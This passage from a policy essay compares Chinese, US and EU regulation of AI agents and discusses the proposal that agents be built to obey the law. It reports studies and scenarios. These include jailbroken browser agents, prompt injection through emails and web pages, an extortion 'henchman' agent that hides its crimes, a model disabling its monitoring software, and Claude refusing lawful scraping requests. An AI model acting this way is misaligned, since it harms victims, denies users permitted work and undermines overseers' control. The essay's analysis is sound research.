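China's requirement affects everyone who offers a covered service to the public, whether or not they sell to the state, while the US order affects only companies that want federal customers. A developer that earns 1% of its revenue from federal agencies can give up that business if it dislikes the terms, but a contractor that depends on federal work can't. A Chinese company that cannot complete its filing risks losing the whole public market. An American vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

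A purchasing condition may still affect the models that other customers use, because training a frontier model is expensive and a developer may prefer to adjust one model for everybody. But the developer can often change a model's tone and politics with standing instructions, and sell the government a version that nobody else uses. The order therefore probably influences the models the public uses less than its critics fear or its supporters hope.

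American law gives the government a reason to influence AI through its purchases. The First Amendment, which protects speech from government control, would make a Chinese-style test of political content very hard to defend in court, but a government has more freedom to choose what it buys. The order itself also describes the federal government as hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

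China's own guide to official use of AI contains no comparable condition. According to CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence*, the guide encourages government offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and prediction, and urges lower levels of government to use the same systems as the levels above them. The guide does not specify how to choose a model, possibly because models on the public market have already been through the filing procedure, so a Chinese official has less to check than an American one.

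### Whether values need agreement first

Keiper and Schulman object that friendly AI presupposes agreement on how to value outcomes, and this objection applies to both policies. Without that agreement, an AI that ranks outcomes has to use somebody's values, and it is friendly only to the people who share them.

China seems to be a counterexample, because the state has used its authority to specify values without waiting for everyone to agree. Officials chose the list of risks with help from the organisations that drafted the standard, which included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Each company then writes its own questions. The choice of values is therefore shared among officials, the drafting organisations and individual companies, with no role for ordinary users.

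But the Chinese test doesn't rank outcomes either. A city might let an agent allocate 100 flats among families, some of whom have waited eight years and others one year with a seriously ill child. Equality and justice are both core socialist values, but neither determines which families should go first. A model can pass the relevant questions by refusing to incite separatism and never insulting the elderly, and still have no basis for choosing between these families. The American principles don't help either, because any order of priority is a judgement about what matters, and the city can't allocate the flats without one.

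So the objection holds for decisions like this one, but it is much less convincing for most of what agents do today. People can agree without a theory of value that an invoice agent shouldn't pay a fraudster, or that a programming agent shouldn't delete the wrong database, even if they would never agree about housing policy. A government can regulate on that basis. Keiper and Schulman were writing about an AI that would act for humanity in general, where every disagreement matters at once. With a narrow agent, someone can identify the few contested choices and give them to a body that answers to the public, such as the city council.

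What a state should prescribe may also depend on whether voters can hold officials accountable for it. An elected council that sets housing priorities can defend them at the next election. A US president is also elected, but voters will rarely see how his definition of neutrality for every federal language model affects a particular answer. China has no competitive elections in which voters could remove the officials who set the required values. Instead of choosing separate values for AI, some legal scholars would have agents obey the law, which at least has a recognised procedure for changing it.

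### What a model's answers reveal about an agent's actions

A model's answers are some evidence of how an agent built on it will behave. If the model insults an ethnic group in conversation, an employer would be foolish to let the agent screen job applicants. Bad answers are a good reason to examine the agent more closely, but good answers are weaker evidence, because the model can give the approved answer about discrimination and still rank applicants unfairly, perhaps without ever mentioning ethnicity.

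*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2024) compared how the same models handled 100 harmful tasks as chatbots and as agents with a web browser. Models that refused a request in conversation often attempted it as agents. When people reworded the requests to get around refusals, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. Developers have since trained newer models specifically for agent work, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to current products. But the result shows that a high refusal rate in conversation need not carry over to an agent, and a regulator relying on the Chinese refusal test would be assuming that it does.

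An agent can also do harm without answering a forbidden question or writing a forbidden sentence. For example, it might follow a hidden instruction in a supplier's email to change the bank details on an invoice. The Chinese standard requires companies to monitor for such "injection attacks", but it recommends assessing them by reviewing their documents and logs. An examiner could find every document in order without testing how the agent responds to a malicious email.

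Testers can learn what an agent does only by giving it tools and a task and recording its actions. This work is unfinished, and the Chinese opinions call for research on testing agents and for officials to explore an evaluation system. The China Software Industry Association had already published a standard specifically about agents' behaviour, *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025).

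The opinions' limits on decisions may be easier to test than their values. An examiner can tell an agent that it may compare train tickets but not buy one, give it access to a saved payment card, and see whether it buys a ticket. Neither the examiner nor the agent needs a position on harmony, so examiners with opposite politics would mark the result the same way. But the test only works once someone has decided that paying needs permission, and the Chinese authorities have not yet told developers whether it does.

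## The proposal that AI agents be built to obey the law

If governments can make AI agents follow the laws that already bind people, they don't have to write a new set of values for them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law place duties directly on agents, and that developers build agents that refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. The agents would otherwise stay loyal to their users. This proposal concerns what an agent does, while the Chinese and American rules on values mostly concern what a model writes.

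### From a loyal agent to a henchman

The argument begins with the many crimes that people commit at a computer, such as fraud, extortion and money laundering. An agent that can do anything an expert can do at a computer will be able to commit them too. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on these expert-level agents because they considered the agents of early 2025 too unreliable to be their main concern.

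In one of their scenarios, set in 2028, a criminal gang tells an agent to find members of an online chat group who have just made money on cryptocurrency, and to extort them. A 16-year-old boy posts a screenshot of a holding worth over $100,000. The agent chooses him as a victim on its own, buys data linking his email address to his real name, and makes fake pornographic images of him. It then writes to him, threatening to send the images to his family and classmates unless he hands over 90% of the holding.

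The agent in this story is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", a perfectly loyal agent that obeys the law only when doing so helps the person it works for. It may obey most laws most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. But it has no reason to testify against its boss for a lighter sentence, and the boss may be able to erase its memory. It could even hide its crimes from the boss, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for henchmen to develop by default, because a law-abiding agent is less useful to anyone who wants to get around the law.

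Making people liable for their agents' acts gives them a reason to avoid henchmen. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep that liability, but they think it deters too little on its own, especially where an agent can conceal what it did or where the law shields the government from being sued. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the risk and what precautions they took. The less predictable an AI agent is, the easier it may be for its user to escape liability.

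O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want to prevent illegal acts by designing agents to obey the law, just as a speed bump slows cars without a police officer. This works only if developers can build such agents. OpenAI and Anthropic already instruct their models to avoid illegal activity, which suggests that they consider the goal realistic, but O'Keefe and colleagues concede that no current training method guarantees that a model will comply.

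O'Keefe first published the idea in online posts in 2022. A reader of *Law-Following AI 1* objected that if a law is obviously a good idea, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. This is true only if the human wants to obey the law, and the gang in the scenario doesn't.

### Duties without rights

The law normally imposes duties on persons, including companies, who also have rights. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to have only the duties. They call an entity a "legal actor" if the law recognises that it can take its own actions and imposes duties on it. An agent could meet both conditions without being able to own property or sue.

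Lawyers already accept that someone can have legal rights without legal duties. A baby can inherit a house but can't commit a crime, because it can't understand the law and adjust its behaviour. An AI agent can do this to some extent, so it could have duties without rights, even if it has no interests for the law to protect. A knife has no legal duties because it can't respond to the law at all. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

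Slavery is the clearest historical case of duties without rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and reject slavery as a model. They also doubt whether a society could withhold rights indefinitely once AI agents became important to its economy.

Companies are a more encouraging precedent. American states grant charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law, and directors who deliberately make their company break the law breach their duty to the company. The law therefore does something to make companies disposed to obey it, as well as punishing those that don't.

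An agent still has no money to pay a fine, so a law that places a duty on an agent must also place one on a person. For example, it might require a developer to take reasonable care that its agent follows the law. The agent's duties would then mainly serve as the standard for judging the developer's work. A legislature could get much the same result by listing the acts that developers must prevent, but that would require a new list, whereas the proposal uses existing law.

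Many existing laws depend on what a person knew or intended, and many scholars deny that an AI can know or intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues offer several replies without committing to any of them. A court could infer an agent's state of mind from evidence, as it does with people. It could treat the agent as knowing whatever was in its input, and it could look at the agent's instructions. The agent's written reasoning might also help, though it isn't always reliable. Alternatively, the law could prohibit an agent's act regardless of its state of mind.

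These options can lead to different results. Suppose an agent selling a used car tells the buyer that the car has never been in an accident. If the agent had read a repair record showing a crash, it broke the rule under every option. If the owner had hidden the record, a court that required knowledge would find no violation, but the agent would still have broken a rule against all false statements in a sale. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest a compromise based on whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. That test would clear the agent and leave the owner responsible for the fraud. The compromise seems better for judging a sale after the fact, but a developer deciding what to train for might still prefer the stricter rule, because it encourages an agent to check before making a claim.

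### A prison without a human warden

O'Keefe and colleagues would first require law-following agents in government work, and they are unsure when the law should require them elsewhere. In their example, a prisoner needs daily medicine for a month to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner loses his sight. Under US federal law he can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf.

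Now suppose the state has replaced the warden with an agent that forges the note. The federal statute applies only to a "person", so the prisoner can't sue the agent. He can't sue the medical staff either, because the agent deceived them. In a state with strong immunity, he can't sue the government. The harm is the same as before, but nobody is liable for it. A legislature could close this gap by making the state liable for its agents, which would be simpler than redesigning them. But damages wouldn't restore the prisoner's sight.

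The law in this example is clear, because the US Supreme Court has held that prison officials may not intentionally interfere with prescribed treatment. If a senior official orders the agent to stop the medicine as a punishment, a law-following agent should refuse and make sure the prisoner keeps getting it. It should probably also keep a record of the order. It doesn't have to decide whether the punishment would improve discipline or whether the official would get away with it.

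Someone who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Soldiers even have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. If AI agents willing to break the law on command replaced these people, the aspiring dictator would need far fewer human accomplices. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore proposes that governments verify that agents will obey the law before giving them official power.

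A government could avoid the problem by not using agents. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when that would be right, but they mention the benefits citizens would lose and the pressure from foreign governments that do use agents. They also think officials may need trusted AI to supervise AI systems they don't trust. A government could still ban agents from particular jobs, and running a prison seems a good candidate until somebody can verify what the agent will do.

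### Law as a public answer to the specification problem

Building AI agents to obey the law is attractive because a government doesn't have to start by defining what is good for people. O'Keefe and colleagues compare obeying the law with two other aims. An agent that follows only its user's intentions will help a criminal user commit crimes. An agent that follows ethical values chosen by its developer may refuse the criminal, but it also lets a small group of companies decide which of everyone else's lawful requests are carried out.

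Laws, by contrast, are mostly written down, and people agree much more about where to find them than about the sources of ethics. In a democracy, elected representatives pass laws, and voters can replace those representatives. When people disagree about what a law means, a court can settle the question, but no comparable body can settle disagreements about ethics.

*Law Informs Code*, a 2022 paper by John Nay, contains an earlier form of this idea. In a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, Nay concedes that law reflects who has held political power and combines human values imperfectly, but he considers it the most democratic expression of what the people it governs value.

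Older proposals for law-abiding machines usually assumed that programmers had to translate each law into code, which works for a speed limit but not for a duty to act "reasonably". Language models, however, can read the statute itself. In LegalBench, a 2023 test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules correctly in 82.2% of cases but recalled them correctly in only 59.2%. GPT-4 is now very old, and an agent that can search for a statute doesn't have to remember it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to look up the law, track changes to it and consult human lawyers in hard cases.

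Law solves only part of the specification problem, however, because most bad work is legal. The agent that closed every complaint at the city office without fixing a pothole, for example, probably broke no criminal law. The proposal limits what an agent may do, but the user still has to explain what the work is for. Courts also usually settle the meaning of a vague law after someone has acted, while an agent has to predict the court's decision before it acts.

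### A call between New York and Berlin

Prediction is harder when two countries' laws differ. Suppose a buyer in New York asks her agent to record a video call with a supplier in Berlin as proof of the price. US federal law and New York law generally let people record their own conversations without telling the other side. German criminal law forbids recording a private conversation without permission.

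The agent may not know whether a German court would apply German law to a recording made by a computer in New York. It can avoid the question by asking the supplier for permission to record. If he refuses, the agent can ask him to confirm the price by email. Either way, the buyer gets her proof and nobody breaks the law in either country.

When two countries' laws differ, following the stricter one can be burdensome, and sometimes it is impossible. A court in one country might order a company to hand over customer records that another country forbids it to export. The company's agent will then violate one of the two laws whatever it does. It should leave the records where they are and pass the decision to a person who can take legal advice and be held responsible for the choice. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should act when the law is uncertain, so a developer would have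 to write a procedure for these cases.

### Whether current agents obey

Researchers have begun to measure how agents treat legal rules. The most detailed results come from *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026), which studies scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. It collects the terms of service of 1,895 popular websites and each site's robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. It classifies 1,626 of the sites as prohibiting scraping and the other 269 as not prohibiting it.

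They then asked agents built on six models to scrape each site's landing page, using eight versions of the request. When the plainest version simply named the site, five of the six agents almost never held back from scraping a prohibited site, while Grok 4.2 held back in 11% of cases. A general reminder that most websites have legal policies made little difference. The table shows the results when the researchers pasted in the site's rules with a strong legal warning, and when they instead told the agent to ignore the rules.

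| Model | Prohibited sites it didn't scrape, after a legal warning | Prohibited sites it didn't scrape, when told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 13.8% | 1.7% |

When the user told Claude to disregard the rules, it refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping, but also 98.5% of the sites that didn't. The first figure alone would look like the behaviour that O'Keefe and colleagues want. The researchers read Claude's answers and found that it was refusing without considering whether the particular site prohibited scraping. It seems to have reacted to the wording of the request. Claude did much better when the prompt contained the site's rules without a warning or an order to ignore them, leaving 83.6% of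 the prohibited sites alone and wrongly refusing only 8.2% of the others.

These figures need careful interpretation because breaking a website's terms is usually a breach of contract rather than a crime, and 101 of the prohibited sites stated their prohibition only in robots.txt. The researchers also counted a single visit to an ordinary page as a violation. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about core criminal and constitutional law, so an agent could fail this test and still refuse to extort a teenager. Developers have also replaced most of these models with newer ones. The results are more worrying as evidence of agents' habits, because agents often scraped a site even after checking its rules.

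Imperial and colleagues compared the agents with 180 human participants and found that people complied about as often but wrongly refused far more often. If people rarely follow a rule, a developer has to decide whether the agent should follow the written rule or the common practice. The proposal implies that it should follow the written rule, but O'Keefe and colleagues don't insist on strict compliance with minor laws.

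Tests in other areas of law have found similar weaknesses. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) covers 600 categories of ordinary request across six areas of EU law. The user never asks for anything illegal, and the test checks whether the agent's use of its tools breaks the law anyway. Giving the agent the text of the relevant regulation improved compliance but didn't ensure it. The test doesn't cover tasks with several steps, where an agent has more opportunities to go wrong. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tend to put finishing the task ahead of complying with US copyright law.

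An agent can also reach a lawful-looking result by unlawful means. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a test that follows every step an agent takes in a task where success and compliance conflict. A regulator would need something like this for the invoice agent, because a correct payment doesn't show whether the agent read confidential emails to find the bank details.

### Checking authority before each act

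A legislature could enforce the duty on people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, for example, that courts could treat using a henchman as a failure to take reasonable care. In high-stakes settings, they want deployers to have to demonstrate that an agent is law-following and get approval before using it. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns that a certificate alone can't guarantee lawful behaviour, and proposes a test of legal compliance that would also count unnecessary refusals. Claude's results on the scraping test show why an examiner needs to measure both compliance and unnecessary refusals.

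Another approach is to check each act from outside the model. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues describe one such system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. They argue that existing technical protocols can identify an agent and confirm that it has permission to use a computer system, but can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the authority to give the permission.

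Blycha and colleagues propose that an independent registry record the agent and tie it to at least one identified legal person, such as a company. The agent would also carry "smart legal instruments", which are computer-checkable legal documents cryptographically linked to the agent. The system would evaluate these documents while the agent was working. A "legal context clause" would bring in the statutes, regulations and court decisions in force at the time of each act. The system would record its verdicts, and the responsible person could revoke the agent's authority, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch".

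For the invoice agent, one clause might limit payments to €5,000. A computer can easily check that and block a payment of €6,000. If the government adds a supplier to its sanctions list on Tuesday, the legal context clause should stop a payment to that supplier on Wednesday, even though nobody has changed the agent or its instructions. A clause that allows only "reasonable" expenses is harder to check because something has to interpret it. If another language model does that, it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

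This approach has the advantage of not relying on the agent's good character. A henchman subject to the check would fail it whenever the check detected an illegal act. The obvious weakness is that criminals won't register their agents. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and consider making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. Banks and shops could then turn unregistered agents away, but this wouldn't stop an agent that breaks into a computer system. Blycha and colleagues also list empirical validation as an open question, so the case for the scheme still rests on its design rather than on evidence that it works.

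### Bad laws and useful discretion

Even perfect enforcement would not prevent harms that the law fails to prohibit. Technology often develops faster than legislation, so an agent could do something terrible that no legislature had considered. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they don't intend law to be an agent's only constraint. Developers could add ethical limits, and agents could reason morally. This reply is sensible, but it brings back some of the disagreement about values that relying on law was meant to avoid. The disagreement would be smaller, though, because most people already accept the prohibitions on fraud and murder.

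An unjust law is a more serious problem, because obeying it can itself be harmful. In the United States in 1850, helping someone escape from slavery was a federal crime, so a law-following agent would have refused to help. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the law sometimes requires immoral acts, and argue only that in a republic it is more legitimate than any other single source of values. They would also limit the duty to obey to important laws, but criminal law is near the top of their list, and the Fugitive Slave Act carried criminal penalties. It is hard to exclude such a law without giving somebody the power to decide which laws are unjust.

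Strict obedience can also prevent useful work when the law is uncertain. A charity might want its agent to publish quotations from a leaked report, even though there is a small chance that a court would find this infringes copyright. A human editor would often accept that risk. O'Keefe and colleagues are also open to agents taking some legal risk, but they don't set a limit.

A limit on legal risk that suits a person may be too generous for an agent, because developers can run many copies. Suppose an editor makes 20 decisions a year, each with a 5% chance of being illegal, so that on average one is illegal. If 10,000 copies of an agent follow the same policy, they will commit about 10,000 illegal acts a year. A limit could depend on the seriousness of the offence, so that an agent could risk a minor copyright claim but not an injury. The total number of copies would also matter, but each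 copy might not know how many others there are. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their ideas but are not meant as a consensus statement.

The objection about government power is harder to answer, because governments make the laws that agents would obey. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the difference between a law and an order. If a president orders an agent to rig an election, the order is illegal and the agent should refuse. But this protection doesn't work against a ruler who can change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An agent that accepted the act as valid would have treated the cabinet's decrees as law, much as most German officials did.

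An agent's other values could help here, because refusing to act is usually legal. A law-following agent could decline to compile a list of dissidents even if the list were lawful, just as a civil servant can resign. But a government that controlled the legislature could make it illegal to build or use agents that refuse official orders. Or, without a new law, it could buy only agents that never refuse a lawful order. Law-following agents are therefore a much better safeguard where independent courts can still strike down a law than where the ruler also controls the courts.

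## The EU AI Act applied to agents

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers companies that put AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before AI agents were in common use, and it entered into force in August 2024. It has no separate rules for agents. It places duties on the companies that build and use them, and those duties depend on what an agent is for and how capable its underlying model is. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on agents themselves.

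### How the Act reaches an agent

The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce content, decisions or other outputs. Agents easily fit this definition. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically also contain a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. An agent can therefore fall under both the rules for AI systems and the rules for general-purpose AI models.

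The Act's rules for AI systems depend mainly on how the systems are used. Most of the demanding rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products that EU law already regulates, and systems intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment, law enforcement and the justice system.

The Act's heaviest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which are about as capable as the most advanced models and could do serious harm across the EU. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards this designation.

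Some rules apply to less risky agents too. The Act bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since 2 August 2026, developers have also had to design agents so that anyone dealing directly with one knows it is AI, unless that is obvious. If the travel agent from earlier telephones the hotel in Lyon, the receptionist should learn that the caller is a machine.

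### Human oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when it behaves strangely, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it with a button or something similar and leave it in a safe state.

This is a sensible list for a machine in a factory, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the list assumes a kind of control that is hard to have over agents. Suppose an agent is sending rejection letters to 280 job applicants, and the overseer notices after 140 letters that it has misread the applications. The stop button can stop the other 140 letters, but it can't unsend the first 140. An agent may also work too fast for a person to follow, particularly if it hands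 parts of the job to other agents. A company could slow it down or require approval for each letter, but this would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

The Act requires less of deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if a serious risk appears. They probably also have to implement the oversight measures that the provider must specify, although Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't clearly require this. Article 26 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. It also preserves their freedom to decide how to organise the oversight measures the provider has indicated, which would make little sense if those measures were optional. But if the instructions only call for regular review by a competent person, a company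 might comply by having someone skim the agent's rankings once a week.

### Loss of control and a model's tendencies

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the Act, and one that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

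Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the Code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An appendix lists model capabilities that can contribute to these risks, such as evading human oversight, and tendencies that can do so, which the Code calls "propensities". These tendencies include misalignment with human intent or values, harmful resistance to goal changes, seeking power, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. O'Keefe and colleagues want something similar, but the Code treats lawlessness as a source of risk for the developer to examine and does not order the model to obey the law.

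The Code's risk assessment is the closest EU law comes to requiring alignment. Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Under the Code, the developer has to work out how this could lead to serious harm and test the model in realistic conditions, including with the tools it would have as an agent. The developer then estimates the risk and compares it with limits it set beforehand, leaving a safety margin for what it may have missed. If the risk is too high, the developer must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If the risk is acceptable, the developer can release the model even if it still sometimes switches off the monitoring software.

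The Code therefore regulates the danger from misalignment rather than misalignment itself. This makes the specification problem more manageable, because developers can test whether a model disables its monitoring without first defining a fully aligned model. But the developer chooses most of the tests and sets the limits, within what the regulator will accept, and a developer in a hurry to release a model has a reason to set loose limits.

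Gardhouse and colleagues think this framework deals with unreliable agents better than the Act's rules for high-risk systems do, because it requires open-ended tests, outside evaluators and reassessment after release. They are less impressed by its safeguards. Training a model to refuse one dangerous request is easier than preventing an agent from gradually adopting a bad strategy over a week of work. The Code mentions making a model's reasoning easier to inspect but doesn't require particular oversight procedures or emergency stops.

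The Code also requires a developer to assign responsibility for these risks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The developer must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

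### From booking travel to screening applicants

Suppose a developer in San Francisco trains a frontier model, builds a general-purpose agent on it and sells subscriptions in Europe. A furniture maker in Ghent subscribes and uses the agent to book travel for its sales staff. The developer is the provider of both the model and the system, and the furniture maker is the deployer. Under Commission guidelines quoted in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a deployer takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, but need not have technical control of it.

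Travel booking isn't on the high-risk list, but the agent could still be high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider has limited its intended purpose and excluded high-risk uses. The exclusion has to be consistent across the instructions, contracts and terms of service, so a disclaimer in the terms isn't enough if the other documents suggest that people could use the agent for hiring. If the developer advertises the agent for any office task, it could therefore be high-risk even though the furniture maker only uses it to book trains.

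The furniture maker then receives 300 applications for a job, and its personnel manager asks the agent to choose the best 20. Screening applicants is a high-risk use. If the developer did not rule out using the agent for recruitment, it remains the provider and must meet the duties on risk management, accuracy and oversight. The furniture maker, as deployer, must monitor the agent, keep its logs and tell the applicants that it is using a high-risk system.

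If the developer had properly excluded recruitment, the furniture maker has changed the agent's purpose and becomes the provider while remaining the deployer. It now has the duties of a company that makes hiring software, although its manager only typed a different request. A developer whose system someone else turns into a high-risk one must normally supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this duty doesn't apply if the developer clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. So the exclusion that makes the furniture maker responsible also removes most of the help it needs, leaving only the general information that model providers owe to companies building on their models.

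The rule makes some sense, because a developer that forbade a use shouldn't have to support it, and employers get a strong reason to respect the exclusion. It works less well if the employer doesn't know about it. It's also unclear whether one request is enough to change a system's purpose, or whether the company has to adopt the new use more formally.

Now suppose the furniture maker connects the agent to its email account, so that the agent can reject applicants without a person reading the letters first. This makes the agent considerably more dangerous, but its legal category doesn't change because it was already high-risk. The provider may change, though. If the developer is still the provider and didn't foresee this tool when it assessed the system, the connection might count as a "substantial modification", which would make the furniture maker the provider. The company that supplies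 the email software has no comparable role under the Act, and its part in managing the risk depends mostly on its contracts.

If the furniture maker adds software that reads applicants' emotions from their faces during video interviews, it probably breaches the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the prohibited practices.

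| What the agent does | Provider | Deployer | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books travel, and the developer has properly excluded high-risk uses | Developer | Furniture maker | No |
| Books travel, and the developer has left recruitment open | Developer | Furniture maker | Yes, under the draft guidelines |
| Screens applicants, and the developer has left recruitment open | Developer | Furniture maker | Yes |
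| Screens applicants despite a proper exclusion | Furniture maker, if the request changes the agent's purpose | Furniture maker | Yes |
| Also sends rejections through an added email tool | As before, unless the tool is a substantial modification | Furniture maker | Yes |

The regulator can change too. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, as well as systems that a developer builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other systems. When the furniture maker becomes the provider, supervision of the hiring agent probably moves from the AI Office to a Belgian authority, even though the model and the software stay the same.

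### Unreliable work, misuse and unequal access

Gardhouse and colleagues examine five problems with agents: human oversight, unreliable performance, misuse, privacy, and equity, including unequal access to the benefits.

Their main example of unreliable performance is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in an office. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who talked it into them. A later version did much better at Anthropic, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An agent's success in one setting may not reliably predict how it will do in another.

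Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently. Accuracy is easy to measure when there is a right answer, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. The furniture maker can't measure it this way, because it will never learn how well the 280 rejected applicants would have done the job. Robustness, or resilience to errors and changing conditions, suits agents better. But the Act mainly associates it with technical faults and backup systems, and a backup system wouldn't have stopped employees from talking Claude into a discount.

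The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. This should catch some problems that a test before release would miss. However, the duty covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that it covers harms from interactions that no provider foresaw. They mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. A provider who examined one station's algorithm on its own might have found nothing wrong with it.

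Criminals can misuse agents by running their own or hijacking someone else's. Anthropic reported that a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude-based agents for cyber-espionage. In another case, hidden instructions on a website made Google's Antigravity agent steal login details and code. The Act and the Code place most of the responsibility for preventing misuse on model providers, who can delay a release, restrict access and protect the model from theft. Providers must also guard against a model copying itself out of the company's control.

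Gardhouse and colleagues identify a weakness in common safeguards, which check for a single harmful request. A refusal filter may stop a person who asks for a complete plan to defraud pensioners, but it is less likely to stop someone who has an agent collect names on Monday, draft friendly letters on Tuesday and set up a payment page on Wednesday. Deployers of high-risk systems have few specific duties to look for such patterns, although they control the agent's accounts and may be the only people who can see all three steps.

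The privacy problem also arises at the furniture maker. Suppose one of the applicants already works there, and the agent once booked her a train to a cancer clinic. It needed that information for the booking but should not use it to help decide whom to promote. EU data protection law already restricts such reuse, and the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the provider's information in any data protection assessment they must carry out. Gardhouse and colleagues object that these assessments work best when a company knows in advance which data it will process and why. A general-purpose agent may combine its records in ways nobody planned.

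They find little binding law on access. The Act encourages companies to make AI usable by people with disabilities or limited digital skills. It also gives small companies preferential access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test systems under supervision. It doesn't require anyone to share the gains from agents. This criticism is accurate but less damaging than their others, because a law modelled on product safety is a poor tool for deciding who can afford an agent. Education, taxation or competition policy would probably do more.

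The Act's rules on fair decisions are stronger but uneven. They require public bodies, private companies providing public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. A city council that screened applicants with the furniture maker's agent would have to do this, but the furniture maker would not, even though rejection can harm an applicant just as much.

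### Standards written largely by industry

Many of the Act's requirements are too general for an engineer to follow directly. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the details, and Gardhouse and colleagues report that the members of the responsible committee come largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups can join, but few have the time or money. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, and more than a thousand participants contributed. Critics complained that several large American developers had privileged access near the end. By mid-2026, 24 model providers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

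There is a practical reason to involve industry, since developers know more about their models than anyone else. The bigger problem is how much developers can decide for themselves afterwards. A standard may explain how to measure an agent's accuracy without setting a minimum score. The Code lists possible safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents, but each developer adopts the ones it considers suitable. Two signatories could therefore protect the public to very different degrees.

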